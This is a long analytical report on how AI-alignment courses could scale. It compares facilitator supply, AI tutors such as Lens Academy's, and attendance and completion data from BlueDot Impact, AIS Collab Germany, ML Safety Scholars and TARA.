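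Piech thinks the teacher matters more than the group. He said of the Stanford course on which Code in Place is modelled that "the secret is who teaches it", according to Stanford Graduate School of Education's *Can a hugely popular college course lose its appeal*. He prefers undergraduates who have recently taken the course, because they speak the same language as their students. If he is right, a recent graduate of an alignment course could be a better facilitator for beginners than a senior researcher. But he was comparing kinds of teacher and did not address how learners do without one.

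A reasonable guess from this evidence is that set dates and the expectation of being missed account for most of the effect on completion, while a facilitator matters more for how much people learn, especially those who are struggling. A provider could test this by randomly assigning applicants to groups with a trained facilitator or groups whose members take turns chairing, with the same readings, dates and attendance rules. The trial would need about 350 people in each format to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in completion from 70% to 60%, and somewhat more because members of a group affect one another. If the self-run groups did nearly as well, the supply of trained facilitators would no longer be the main limit on the growth of cohort courses.

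### Finding enough facilitators

In 2022, BlueDot Impact struggled to find enough good facilitators for its alignment course. It had offered places to 342 people, or about 43 groups if each had eight members. It sent last-minute messages to people it knew, asking them to help or suggest someone. Code in Place, by contrast, had attracted more than 1,000 applicants for its teaching roles within a week.

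BlueDot's solution was to pay Teaching Fellows, who work half-time to full-time. Candidates lead a mock discussion, and those it hires receive training and then a lot of practice. BlueDot also began tracking attendance and breaking up poorly attended groups, so that those who still came would be with other active participants. This also saves facilitators time, since a discussion takes two hours whether three or eight people attend.

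As calculated earlier, 10,000 learners need 12,500 facilitator hours at ten hours of discussion per group, not counting preparation. Code in Place asked its volunteers for an hour and a half a week to lead a one-hour section. Allowing the same proportion of time for preparation raises the total to 18,750 hours, or 15 hours per group.

The earlier figure of 125 Teaching Fellows, with ten groups each, assumes that all 10,000 learners start together. If the provider spread them over eight rounds a year, each round would have 1,250 learners in about 156 groups, which 16 full-time fellows could lead. On the same schedule, a million learners a year would need about 1,600 fellows. That is a large staff for a non-profit, but far smaller than that of a medium-sized city's school system.

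The cost is also manageable. A fellow who works 40 hours a week on ten groups spends 200 hours on 80 people in five weeks, or two and a half hours each. At an assumed £30 an hour, that is £75 per participant. BlueDot expected to spend £550 per student in 2024, when its courses were longer, so facilitator pay need not be the largest part of the budget. It may be harder to find 1,600 people who understand the subject and lead discussions well, since BlueDot estimates that only about 2,000 people work full-time on AI safety.

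Volunteers would cost less, but a provider would need many more of them. If each volunteer led one group, 10,000 learners would need 1,250 volunteers, slightly more than the 1,136 that Code in Place recruited in 2021. But Code in Place could recruit from the large programming industry, while 1,250 people is more than half of BlueDot's estimate of the size of the AI safety field. An alignment course would have to recruit most of its volunteers from its own graduates.

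Piech and colleagues found that 34% of surveyed students were willing to lead a section in future. If six of the eight people in each group finish, one in six finishers must become a facilitator for the course to stay the same size. If a third of finishers did so, the course could double with every round. But some students who say they are willing may not volunteer when it means giving up five evenings. Not all volunteers return, either. Three-quarters of the section leaders in 2023 were new to the role, so organizers have to keep recruiting.

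A graduate who becomes a facilitator after misunderstanding an argument may pass the mistake on to eight people, one of whom then teaches the next group. Programming courses mostly avoid this risk because students can run a program to see whether the section leader's advice was right. Students have no similar test for an explanation of how an AI system might deceive its developers. Providers can limit the risk with mock discussions, written notes on common misunderstandings and an expert who visits each group once.

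### Groups that meet in person

A provider can reach more people through local groups without hiring anyone. AI Safety Montréal began its current course, which uses BlueDot's curriculum, on 23 November 2026. The discussions last three hours, an hour longer than BlueDot's Zoom discussions, and can be in French if the group prefers, although the readings are in English.

AI Safety Montréal selects applicants it expects to do the readings, come every week and act on what they learn. If nearly everyone is still attending at the last session on 21 December, that will be partly because of this selection, and perhaps partly because the group met in person. With 10 to 12 participants, the result would also be weak evidence of what to expect in other cities.

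Open courses have had local groups for years. *For Best Results, Pair MOOCs With In-Person Support* (Goldberg and Ladd, 2019) describes an open course on entrepreneurship that Michael Goldberg taught from 2014. Nearly 37,000 people joined its first two rounds. Yvette Mazariegos, a business owner in Belize, watched each video alone and then again with others at screenings the US Embassy organised at a local university. She found that the discussions helped her apply the material to her business.

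Among people who completed the course, 37% had met local entrepreneurs for their assignments and 11% had teamed up with fellow students outside the course. Goldberg and Ladd conclude that open courses work best with in-person support. But they give no matching figures for people who dropped out, and students who did more of the assignments would have had more of these meetings. The same problem affects their finding that people who completed the course were over a third more likely to start a company than those who didn't.

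The screenings in Belize are still a useful model, because the embassy organised them and most of the teaching came from the recorded course. Alignment providers could ask university departments, ministries or professional societies to host groups in the same way. These organisations have rooms, and their members already know one another, which might make it more awkward to stop coming. A host would need less expertise than a facilitator, but somebody would still have to answer technical questions, perhaps a researcher who joins by video for the last twenty minutes.

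## AI tutors in place of human teaching time

A facilitator in a cohort course explains the material, keeps the discussion going and notices who is missing. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now explain most subjects cheaply and at any hour. With their help, alignment courses might need fewer than one facilitator for every eight people, depending on which of a facilitator's jobs learners need a person to do.

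### Lens Academy

Lens Academy, a free non-profit platform that ran its first course in early 2026, combines an AI tutor with weekly groups. It argues that most introductions to AI safety measure whether people have read something, and that many of those people still can't explain why alignment is hard. After learners read part of an article or watch a clip, the tutor asks them to explain the idea in their own words, then responds and helps them improve their explanation. AI also marks the tests, which include written answers and spoken role-play.

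*Reflections on Lens Academy*, a participant's account of a later six-week course, describes a fixed routine after each chapter. Learners write down everything they remember before looking back at the text, then note what confused them or seemed doubtful, and finally answer questions.

Anyone can join Lens Academy without applying. Signing up takes two minutes, according to *Enrollments Open*, which announced a round starting in June 2026. Software forms the groups, sends the calendar invitations, moves people who miss a meeting and records attendance. Lens Academy aims for a cost of under $10 for each additional student.

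The first cohort had 20 students and lasted seven weeks. By August, Lens Academy was offering several courses, including a five-day intensive, according to its *Announcing Forecasting, Modeling, and Shaping AI Futures*. None of these announcements includes how many people enrolled in later rounds or how many finished any round. The June announcement quotes four comments from earlier learners. Two praise the discussions or the other participants, and none mentions the tutor, but Lens Academy chose the quotations, so they are weak evidence either way.

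Lens Academy has automated most of the office work, but a volunteer still leads each weekly meeting. It told potential co-founders that its founder, Luc Brinkman, expects to have fewer than five staff and perhaps hundreds of part-time volunteers. If 500 volunteers each led one group of eight in eight rounds a year, they could teach 32,000 people. At that rate, teaching a million people a year would require more than 15,000 volunteers. The $10 target counts the volunteers' time as free. To grow without adding volunteers, Lens Academy would have to show that people learn and stay in the course without the meeting.

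### What people learn in an hour

The best-known trial of an AI tutor took place in a Harvard physics course in autumn 2023. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, compared the tutor with a class where students worked on problems together, with feedback from experienced instructors. Half of the 194 students used the tutor in the first week while the others went to class, and the groups swapped the next week. Students learned more in less time with the tutor, and felt more engaged and motivated, according to the published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025).

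The class was a demanding comparison because Harvard had refined it over many years, but the tutor had expert help too. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported that Kestin gave the tutor the feedback notes he had prepared for the class and told it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer.

Newer models seem to need less preparation. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI tutors, given only brief instructions, on questions modelled on the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate schools. The analysis covered 2,383 paid participants. Each took one test before and another after an hour spent with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos.

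People with an AI tutor improved by about six percentage points more than those who watched videos. Human tutors did 0.6 points better than AI tutors, with a plausible range from 2.2 points in favour of the humans to 1.0 in favour of the AI. By the researchers' standard, the two were equivalent in mathematics, but the verbal results were too uncertain to show whether they were equivalent there. Some of the gain may have come from practice questions, which people can do without a tutor. The researchers did not test what participants remembered months later, or whether they would have come back for a second hour without pay.

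The same study suggests that the $10 target is realistic. An hour of tutoring cost 7 cents with the cheapest model, which did about as well as the human tutors, and $21 with the most expensive. At those rates, an hour of tutoring a week for six weeks would cost Lens Academy between 40 cents and $127 per learner.

A longer trial found gains over whole terms. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) followed 7,200 students in 55 classes on subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Instructors designed their own AI tools, including tutors, practice questions and simulated clients. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start using the tools at once and which would wait a term. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 SD (plausible range 0.06 to 0.59), about as much as the most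 optimistic estimate of what live teaching adds to an online course. However, every class had a human instructor, so the trial measured the benefit of adding AI to human teaching.

AI can also reduce learning if it just gives people answers. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave a random half of their participants an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of two experiments, with 585 people, the assistant group then solved 71% of the remaining problems, compared with 77% for the others. Most of the harm occurred among the 61% of assistant users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this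 difference may partly reflect who they were, although the groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand.

Other evidence is more favourable. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that people scored higher on a knowledge test after studying and writing with AI, as Northcutt and colleagues note. On balance, a well-designed AI tutor can probably teach an hour of settled material about as well as a competent person. Lens Academy's practice of asking learners to explain first fits this evidence, though learners who want a quick answer can open another chatbot.

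### When learners can ignore the tutor

In most of these trials, people used the AI because researchers had assigned it or because they were studying for a grade. Participants in a free course can ignore it. Even among the instructors in Li and colleagues' study, about half described uneven use, and one said that some students used the tool a lot while the rest tried it once.

The most relevant evidence comes from Stanford's Code in Place. In the fourth week of the 2023 course, researchers randomly chose 3,581 of the 5,831 active students, gave them access to GPT-4 (a leading model at the time), and emailed them about it. Nine days later, everyone could take an optional exam. Of the students with access, 44.1% took it, compared with 48.4% of the others. The students with access also completed less homework.

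Only 14% of the students with access had used the chatbot by then. *The GPT Surprise* estimates that using it raised their exam scores by 6.9 points out of 100, but the plausible range is from almost nothing to 14 points. The method attributes an average difference of less than one point across everyone offered the chatbot entirely to the one in seven who used it, which also multiplies any error by seven. The fall in exam participation is much more certain than the gain in scores.

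The students who used the chatbot can't account for most of that fall in exam participation. They made up 14% of students, so their own participation rate would have had to drop by about 30 points to lower the overall rate by 4.3 points. Since 62% of them took the exam, 93% would have had to take it without the chatbot, which is nearly twice the comparison group's rate. The announcement therefore probably discouraged some students who never opened the chatbot.

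The researchers suggest several reasons. Students hoping for programming jobs may have concluded that AI would take those jobs, or felt inadequate beside a program that codes so easily. Others may have distrusted AI, which could be a bigger problem in a course about its dangers. Some may have left to learn from ChatGPT directly, which would not have hurt their education. In the least developed countries, by contrast, 42% of students with access took the exam, compared with 28% of those without. That comparison covers only 180 people, and the difference could be due to chance.

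A provider that looked only at its usage records would have reached the opposite conclusion about the chatbot, because 62% of students who used it took the exam, compared with 41% of those who had access but didn't use it. This gap is largely a selection effect, since the students who used the chatbot had also attended more sections before it became available.

Interest in optional tutors also tends to fade. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) describes 11,406 students at several institutions who had access to an AI tutor. About 61% tried it, and half of those had five conversations or fewer. The number of users peaked early in the semester and then fell, though those who remained used it more. In *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026), students rated an AI-supported exercise highly when researchers assigned it, but few chose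 it when they could pick their own materials.

*Handling Students Dropouts in an LLM-driven Interactive Online Course Using Language Models* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes an introductory AI course at a Chinese university in which AI did all of the teaching. An AI teacher presented the slides, and the 186 students could talk to it, to AI teaching assistants and to simulated classmates. Even so, 76 students (41%) did not reach the end of the six chapters. Of those, 34 finished no chapters and 22 finished only one, so most dropouts left early, as they do in ordinary open courses.

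A completion rate of 59% is high for an online course, but these students all came from one university, and completion meant only that the AI teacher had shown them every slide. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the AI teacher made students more or less likely to finish. Students who wrote more to the AI got further in the course, but they may have been more motivated from the start.

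The researchers also had a language model write personal emails to students who seemed likely to leave. Logins rose from 14 in the three days before the emails to 25 in the three days after, and eight of the students who returned had received an email. Those eight had been away for 53 days on average, so the emails probably prompted some of them to return. But the researchers did not choose the recipients at random, and students who log in again may still not finish the course.

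### Why better explanations may not keep people

An AI tutor can help learners who are stuck, but many people leave before they have done enough work to get stuck, and most of them say they lacked time. The tutor can't help until the learner opens the page, whereas a weekly group meets at a set time whether or not everyone feels like coming. Software can message people who miss a session, but the large trials of prompts and reminders give little reason to expect this to help much, and most people would probably feel less obliged to show up for a program than for a person.

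Better teaching could still help some people stay. A lawyer who would have given up on a machine learning paper may continue if the tutor can explain it, and Harvard's students felt more motivated. But better learning does not necessarily increase persistence. In the 19-university trial, exam scores rose with no detectable change in engagement or in students' ratings of the course. Li and colleagues estimated that engagement fell by 0.07 SD, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.35 to a rise of 0.20.

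The Lens Academy participant similarly said that the tutor cleared up unfamiliar terms and difficult passages, while weekly check-ins with a partner on the same course made it easier to stay disciplined. This is one opinion, from someone who finished the course. Accountability partners had only a temporary effect in the large trial in open courses, but Lens Academy's partners may do better because they are preparing for the same meeting.

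How much this matters depends on whether a provider is short of facilitators or of suitable learners. The invented figures below compare a facilitated cohort with a course that has only an AI tutor. In this example, the tutor teaches slightly better, but fewer people stay in the course.

| | Cohort with a facilitator | AI tutor alone |
|---|---|---|
| People who start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who finish | 600 | 200 |
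| Average gain of those who finish | 15 points | 20 points |
| Teaching cost | £75,000 | £10,000 |
| Cost per finisher | £125 | £50 |

With these figures, the AI course is much cheaper per finisher. A provider that can find 3,000 equally interested people can get 600 of them to finish for £30,000. Losing most of the audience may be acceptable for a general introduction. But a provider that wants to train the staff of a small regulator, or the few hundred security engineers in a country who might change career, can't replace the people who drop out.

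Lens Academy could measure both effects, because its software already assigns people to groups. It could give a random half of its learners the tutor and, separately, place a random half in weekly groups. With about 800 learners, it would have a good chance of detecting an increase in completion from 40% to 50% due to either the tutor or the groups. It should also record what learners do after the tutor responds. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,235 pieces of student code and found large differences in how students responded to feedback from two AI tutors. Ratings of the feedback's teaching quality did not show these differences.

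### Helping facilitators instead of replacing them

AI can also advise human tutors. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 783 paid tutors who taught mathematics by text chat to about 1,000 American schoolchildren. When a child made a mistake, tutors with access to the system could press a button to see suggested replies, modelled on how experienced teachers think through errors, and then use, edit or ignore them.

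Children passed the short test at the end of a lesson 66% of the time when their tutor had the system and 62% when the tutor did not. Among the tutors their employer had rated lowest, the pass rate rose from 56% to 65%, about level with the best-rated tutors. The system cost about $20 per tutor a year. It had no measurable effect on children's participation, their opinion of the tutor or their end-of-year test scores. But the children often switched between tutors with and without the system, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting such effects. The lessons also took place in school, where children can't simply stop coming.

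This approach could increase the number of people able to lead a group, though each group would still need a facilitator. That would help alignment courses, which may have to recruit most of their volunteers from recent graduates. However, a facilitator with eight people talking on Zoom has little time to read suggestions, so they may work better before the meeting. Some instructors in Li and colleagues' study read their students' conversations with the AI to see where the students had got confused, and a facilitator could use a summary of such conversations to plan the discussion.

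Kestin and colleagues recommend using AI to introduce new material so that class time can go to harder work, such as projects and group problems (Harvard University, 2024). If an alignment course did this and cut its weekly discussion from two hours to one, 10,000 learners would need 6,250 hours of discussion instead of 12,500, and they would still have a group expecting them each week. Nobody seems to have tested whether an hour is enough for eight people to have a good argument about AI policy.

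### Marking answers when experts disagree

Physics problems and GRE questions have right answers that whoever sets up the tutor can supply. Researchers who have spent years on whether companies can safely build AI far more capable than people disagree, so nobody can give the tutor a right answer to that question. Lens Academy calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it has no agreed framework yet.

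An AI tutor can still check a learner's reasoning when the conclusion is in dispute. One example is the argument that an AI system trained to win people's approval may learn to deceive them. The tutor can check whether the learner has the steps in the right order, knows which assumptions they depend on and can give the best reply from a critic. Those questions have reasonably clear answers. According to *Reflections on Lens Academy*, the tutor's feedback points out strong reasoning and assumptions that the learner could challenge.

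But a marking scheme can also reward agreement with the course. Lens Academy teaches that misaligned superintelligence is the central risk, and it built one introductory course around the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A learner who understood the book and rejected its conclusion might score lower than one who repeated it. Lens Academy writes its learning goals separately from the readings so that experts can review them, which is a sensible precaution if some of those experts disagree with the course. It could also ask researchers with opposing views to write strong answers to the same question, then check whether the AI gives them equal marks.

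A volunteer facilitator who misunderstands an argument misleads eight people at a time, while a flaw in an AI tutor can affect every learner. The provider can fix the flaw for everyone at once, but beginners are unlikely to notice and report it. Thousands of people who discuss the same question with the same model may also end up with more similar opinions than people taught by hundreds of different facilitators.

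One instructor in the 19-university trial rewrote the AI tutor's instructions several times, but the tutor kept answering the questions meant for discussion. If this happened in an alignment course, participants could arrive at the meeting with the same ready-made answer. Role-play may be a better use of AI. Eight of the classes in the trial had students question simulated people or organisations, and Lens Academy offers something similar by voice. An AI could play a company executive who opposes a pause in development one day and a regulator who wants one the next, and the group could then argue about who was right.

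## Attendance and completion in remote alignment courses

Almost all the evidence so far comes from courses on other subjects. Alignment courses have their own records, but these cover few rounds and use different definitions of completion. At the start of 2023, BlueDot Impact had only patchy reports from participants on attendance at its discussions. It then built a video-call system that records who joins, and the most detailed figures come from two rounds of its alignment course in 2024.

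### BlueDot's alignment course in 2024

The round of BlueDot Impact's AI Alignment course that began in March 2024 had seven weekly discussions of the readings, followed by four weekly meetings where participants reported on their own projects. Jones (2024), BlueDot's curriculum developer, reviewed the round that July in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* and reported that 74% of participants attended the last discussion and 36% submitted a project. In the next round, from June to October, 67% attended the last discussion and 50% submitted a project, according to BlueDot Impact.

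The table shows these and other measures as shares of participants. The share who missed at most one session comes from a companion review, *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024).

| Measure | Early 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended the last discussion of the readings | 44% | 74% or 71% | 67% |
| Attended the first project meeting | – | 54% | – |
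| Attended the last project meeting | – | 39% | – |
| Submitted a project | 17% | 36% | 50% |
| Missed at most one session | – | about 30% | – |
| Submitted a high-quality project | – | 15% | 28% |

The 44% for early 2023 is BlueDot's best estimate, since it had no proper attendance records then. The two figures for March 2024 come from different reviews. According to BlueDot's review of the June round, 71% of March participants attended "session 8", but in Jones's numbering session 8 was the first project meeting, which 54% attended. BlueDot probably meant the last discussion, which was the eighth meeting because the March round had an introductory session numbered zero, and had revised the figure down slightly from 74%.

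If that interpretation is right, attendance at the end of the readings was a few points lower in June. BlueDot suspects this was because a new session on making models robust and controlling untrustworthy ones made the course a week longer.

BlueDot kept three-quarters of its March participants if retention is measured by attendance at the last discussion, or a third if it is measured by finished work. The attendance measure is fairly loose, because someone can miss three weeks and come back for the last discussion. To earn a certificate, participants had to attend almost all the discussions, or attend most of them and submit a project of at least moderate quality.

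Attendance rates also depend on who counts as a participant. Jones (2024) reports in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that 93% of people who confirmed a place attended their group's introductory meeting. If the 74% is also a share of everyone who confirmed, about 80% as many people attended the last discussion as attended the introductory meeting.

Professionals attended 7.6 sessions on average, undergraduates 5.9 and high-school students 4.5, even though Jones had set a very high bar for admitting high-school students. Part of the gap comes from people who never attended a session. The averages imply that this was true of about 11% of professionals and 22% of undergraduates. Both shares are higher than the 7% who missed the introductory meeting, perhaps because the averages include people who never confirmed their places. Jones thinks professionals attend more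 because they keep regular hours and are more serious about a course they take on top of a job. Their higher attendance is encouraging for efforts to recruit mid-career engineers and civil servants into the field.

### Why more people finished projects

The rise in project submissions from 17% to 36% is weak evidence about the teaching. BlueDot Impact first tried projects in the 2023 round, and it explains that they were closer to career planning than to research. The rise from 36% to 50% is more informative, because participants in both 2024 rounds had a similar task.

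In March, BlueDot split up the groups after the readings ended and put people with similar projects together, hoping they could help one another. Many participants now had a new meeting time and a group of strangers. Attendance fell from 74% to 54% in one week. Open courses also lose participants between chapters, but this drop was larger. One facilitator told Jones that the new groups were "much less engaged and had a much higher attrition rate".

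In June, the groups stayed together. BlueDot Impact also gave participants templates for the proposal and the write-up, had them set goals and report on them each week, required them to comment on one another's work, and showed them good projects from March. It is not sure which of these changes helped, if any. It suggests that people feel more accountable to a group they have already met with for two months, and that templates help those who don't know how to begin. Participants in both rounds said the main benefit of the project meetings was having to meet a goal. Some found their group's comments less useful because the others were working on different subjects, a problem the March arrangement was meant to solve.

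Roughly half of those who attended the last discussion submitted a project in the March round, and three-quarters did in the June round. If each round had about 300 people, chance would rarely produce such a large difference. But BlueDot made all the changes at once and kept no group on the old arrangement. It had also rewritten its application form and replaced its advertisements, so the June participants may have been more interested in projects from the start.

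BlueDot also suggests that the longer course may have already lost the people who would have quit when the projects began. This could explain why attendance fell less at that point in June, but it can't explain why more people submitted projects, because the 50% is a share of all participants, including those who left early.

The evidence on quality is weaker. Judges rated 56% of June's projects as high-quality, compared with 42% of March's, which BlueDot translates into 28% and 15% of all participants. But for June, BlueDot recruited judges through a public advertisement and tested them on a sample project, whereas before it had used its own staff, facilitators and contacts. It also publicised the marking criteria earlier, so participants could tailor their projects to them. BlueDot itself thinks only that most people's sense of what makes a good research idea went from "poor" to "okay".

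During the June round, BlueDot also tried giving feedback on project proposals, but it concluded that this did not explain the improvement. The other changes should be tested too. For example, BlueDot could give the templates to a random half of its groups and compare submission rates between the two halves.

### Groups that shrink

When a quarter or a third of a course's participants leave, some groups lose far more people than others. One March participant told Jones that only two or three people came to their group regularly. When BlueDot broke up the smallest groups, their members moved to other groups, sometimes at a new time. In June, several participants and facilitators told BlueDot that this was frustrating. BlueDot gave one group little warning and no chance to continue, and later considered this a mistake.

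Jones also counted 1,052 requests from participants to switch groups during the March round, and staff had to handle about 160 of them by hand. Switching lets someone who is travelling make up a session, but it leaves their usual group smaller that week. In BlueDot Impact's interviews with June participants, some said they felt less connected to a group they had switched into and were more hesitant to speak there. Most of those interviewed named learning in a group as a reason they had stayed. BlueDot also invited people who had dropped out to be interviewed, but none replied.

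In March, BlueDot tried removing anyone who missed two sessions in a row. A bug sent removal notices to some people who had been attending, and absences did not clearly fall. The policy would be worth trying again without the bug, since a facilitator can plan better for five people who will come than for eight who might.

This problem is easier to handle in larger courses. Jones found groups easier to manage in March because the round was larger than earlier ones. Staff can usually find a group with a free place at a suitable time when there are a hundred to choose from, but may not when there are only five.

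### Other programmes from application to finish

AIS Collab Germany runs free weekly discussion groups on AI safety, mostly online, for students and professionals. In winter 2023, 118 people applied, 63 attended at least once and 30 finished. In summer 2024, 83 applied, 82 were accepted, 60 attended at least once and 38 finished.

In summer 2022, the Center for AI Safety ran ML Safety Scholars, a full-time online programme that taught machine learning and its safety problems, mainly to undergraduates. Woodside, who managed it, reports more than 450 applicants, 63 graduates and 41 drop-outs, four of whom neither handed in the first assignment nor got in touch.

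TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, ran for 14 weeks in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025. Participants met in person every Saturday, with help from a remote teaching assistant. Of 46 applicants, 21 were accepted and 19 finished.

| Programme | Finished | Share of applicants | Share of those admitted | Share of those who started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS Collab Germany, winter 2023 | 30 | 25% | about 26% | 48% |
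| AIS Collab Germany, summer 2024 | 38 | 46% | 46% | 63% |
| ML Safety Scholars, 2022 | 63 | under 14% | 61% | 63% |
| TARA, 2025 | 19 | 41% | 90% | – |

These programmes set very different standards. ML Safety Scholars had to pass all but two of their assignments, and TARA required a project and attendance at ten of the 14 Saturdays. AIS Collab Germany was more lenient. Its weekly attendance in summer 2024 ended at about 48%. If the base is the 60 people who ever came, 29 attended the last meeting, so around nine of the 38 finishers must have missed it. Fewer than five people in its groups did the optional project in winter, and two did in summer. It now recommends making projects compulsory and offering a small prize.

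Final-week attendance, which allows a closer comparison with BlueDot, was about 40% and 48% in AIS Collab Germany's two rounds and between 67% and 74% in BlueDot's. BlueDot selected its participants, while AIS Collab Germany accepted almost everyone. BlueDot also had paid staff to follow up with people and rearrange groups. The figures don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

Nearly half of the German applicants in winter 2023 never came to a meeting. Only 7% of people with a confirmed place at BlueDot missed the introductory meeting, some because of a storm or a delayed flight. BlueDot confirms people only after they enter their availability, and many who would not have come probably drop out at that step. This lets staff form groups from people who are likely to attend, though it doesn't retain any more learners. AIS Collab Germany has recommended that its organisers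 also collect availability in advance.

According to the same report, AI Safety Collab, the related international programme, received 372 applications in 2025, accepted 312 people and placed 236 in groups. The report lists 76% of those accepted as active, up from 73% in summer 2024. However, people counted as active in 2024 only if they had attended a session, while in 2025 they needed only to have a group, so the two figures can't show whether attendance changed. Across 11 rounds of various courses, AI Safety Collab has had 2,361 applicants, more than 1,000 participants and 173 trained facilitators, or about one facilitator for every six participants, according to the page for its newest course, the Better Futures Fellowship. The page does not give the number who finished. If 55% did, as in the two German rounds combined, the total would be about 550 to 600.

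### Stipends and deposits

ML Safety Scholars paid students $500 a week, or $4,500 in all, and withheld the final payment from anyone who did not graduate. About 40% still left. The most common reasons were personal, family or health problems (13 people) and wanting to spend time on other things (12). Eight found the material harder or slower than expected. The organizers had asked on the application form whether people had 30 to 40 hours a week free, but many thought this was an exaggeration.

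Woodside thinks the stipend mainly affected who could take part. Most graduates said they could not or would not have joined without it, and only five said money was their main reason. The stipend also attracted some dishonest students. He suspected 19 people of copying assignments, and at least two appeared to have enrolled intending only to copy. Struggling students copied more often, so he recommends accepting some late work without asking why, which might also keep people from dropping out after a missed deadline.

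He also regretted the timing of the deadlines. Students had an extra week to hand in each week's work, and many used it to start the week's lectures late. He would now set more frequent deadlines, each due as soon as students should have finished the work, much like the evenly spaced deadlines that worked best in the proofreading experiment. The weekly discussions also went badly. There were too few teaching assistants to lead every small group, so the assistants moved between breakout rooms, where some students found that nobody else had a camera or microphone on. Other providers could have the same problem if they leave groups without a leader, although groups might do better if students took turns as chair.

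Each TARA participant paid a deposit of A$150 and got A$165 back on finishing. TARA's 90% completion rate is the highest of any programme here, but with only 21 people the plausible range runs from about 70% to 99%. The deposit was only one of several likely reasons people kept coming. They also lived in the same city, worked in pairs all day and expected to see one another the next Saturday. The deposit may also have deterred people who were unsure of their plans from applying.

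TARA may have kept more people than ML Safety Scholars partly because it took about 11 hours a week, which is easier to fit around other commitments than 30 or 40. Money alone can't explain the difference, because students who left ML Safety Scholars gave up far more than A$150. TARA's graduates guessed, on average, that they would have had a 42% chance of completing the same material alone. Even that may be too high, since many people who plan to finish an open course don't.

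TARA cost A$899 per participant, with free rooms and volunteer organisers, while ML Safety Scholars spent at least $4,000 per graduate on stipends alone. A stipend makes sense for people who would otherwise need a summer job. For professionals with an income, a Saturday course with a deposit looks like much better value, even if the deposit itself has little effect.

AI Safety Montréal is now running a similar programme, *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals*, which began on 21 November 2026. It also has 14 full Saturdays, up to 12 places per session and much of the same material, but its refundable deposit is larger, at $300. Participants can start at any time and follow their own plans, so it will also show whether people keep coming when they are not all on the same schedule.

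BlueDot considered charging for its courses and decided against it. When Jones asked people the most they would pay, answers ranged from $85 to $2,000, and several promising civil servants and students said any cost could stop them from joining. A refundable deposit would be less of an obstacle, but participants would still need the money at the start. BlueDot could waive the deposit for anyone who asks, but those people may be the ones it would have helped most.

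### A fairer comparison with open courses

In his review of the March round, Jones compared its 74% attendance with completion rates of 2% to 15% for eight-week open courses. This comparison makes BlueDot look better than it should, because the open-course rates include everyone who clicked to register, while BlueDot's participants had written an application, won a place and told BlueDot when they were free. Jones also mentioned university tutorials, where attendance is often between 30% and 60%, but students who skip those may still pass the course.

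AIS Collab Germany offers a better comparison because it turned almost nobody away. In one round 25% of applicants finished, and in the other 46% did. In open courses, about 12% to 35% of people who say they mean to finish do so, depending on the survey. People who apply for a weekly meeting have probably thought more about whether they have time than people who tick a box in a survey, so part of even this difference is a selection effect. The German groups also measured completion by attendance, whereas open courses usually require a passing grade. The advantage of a cohort course is therefore probably real but much smaller than comparing 74% with 5% suggests.

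In 2024, BlueDot's course took about three months, longer than many open courses, so a short length doesn't explain that year's good results. The standard course now lasts five weeks, and the shorter length might improve results.

It is less clear how much BlueDot's selection raised attendance. Among people admitted in March, those with the highest application scores were no more likely than the rest to miss at most one session (28% compared with 30%) and hardly more likely to submit a high-quality project. The scores were therefore a poor predictor of attendance, at least among people good enough to get in. Jones suspects that the best applicants were keener but also busier. The people BlueDot rejected might still have attended less. In the June round, 35% of them had misunderstood what the course was about, according to BlueDot Impact's *Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications*,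 and many of those would presumably have left once they found out.

How people heard of the course seemed to matter more. In March, the average drop-out rate was 17%. It was 7% among people who had found the course through a search engine and 33% among those who came from LinkedIn advertisements, though BlueDot admitted few of the LinkedIn applicants. Applicants from Rational Animations, a YouTube channel, had about the same low acceptance rate, but only 9% of those admitted dropped out. Once a provider has reached everyone already looking for a course, it will have to advertise to people who are not. If the LinkedIn figure is typical of such people, the provider should expect a larger share of each new intake to drop out.

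The records can't show whether this has happened at BlueDot. Although its courses have kept growing, it does not seem to have published attendance for any round since June 2024. Its home page advertises the number of alumni and the share who find jobs, but not a completion rate. The missing attendance and completion figures are the most important gap in the record, because the data should already exist.

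Intensive courses have the same gap. In 2024, BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Fast-Track* compressed the material into five days, with two hours of reading and a 90-minute discussion each day. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Fast-Track* required people to attend all five discussions to earn a certificate. That is stricter than the rule for the March course, so certificate rates from the two formats would not be comparable. BlueDot has also tried a residential course, which its *Context Week* describes as four days in Berkeley, California, in late summer 2026 with 24 participants. Nearly all of them would probably stay, since they had already set aside the time and travelled there.

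Even if intensives had a higher completion rate, that would not prove the format is better, because they exclude anyone who can't free up a week. BlueDot could test whether it is by asking applicants if both versions would suit them and randomly assigning those who say yes.

### Where participants live

Remote alignment courses mostly reach people in rich countries. In BlueDot's March 2024 round, 94% of the strongest participants and 81% of the others came from countries with an average income above $20,000 per person. BlueDot's participants were probably more concentrated in rich countries than those in Harvard and MIT's open courses. In 2017–18, 56% of registrations for those courses came from countries with a very high Human Development Index, a category that includes some countries with average incomes below $20,000.

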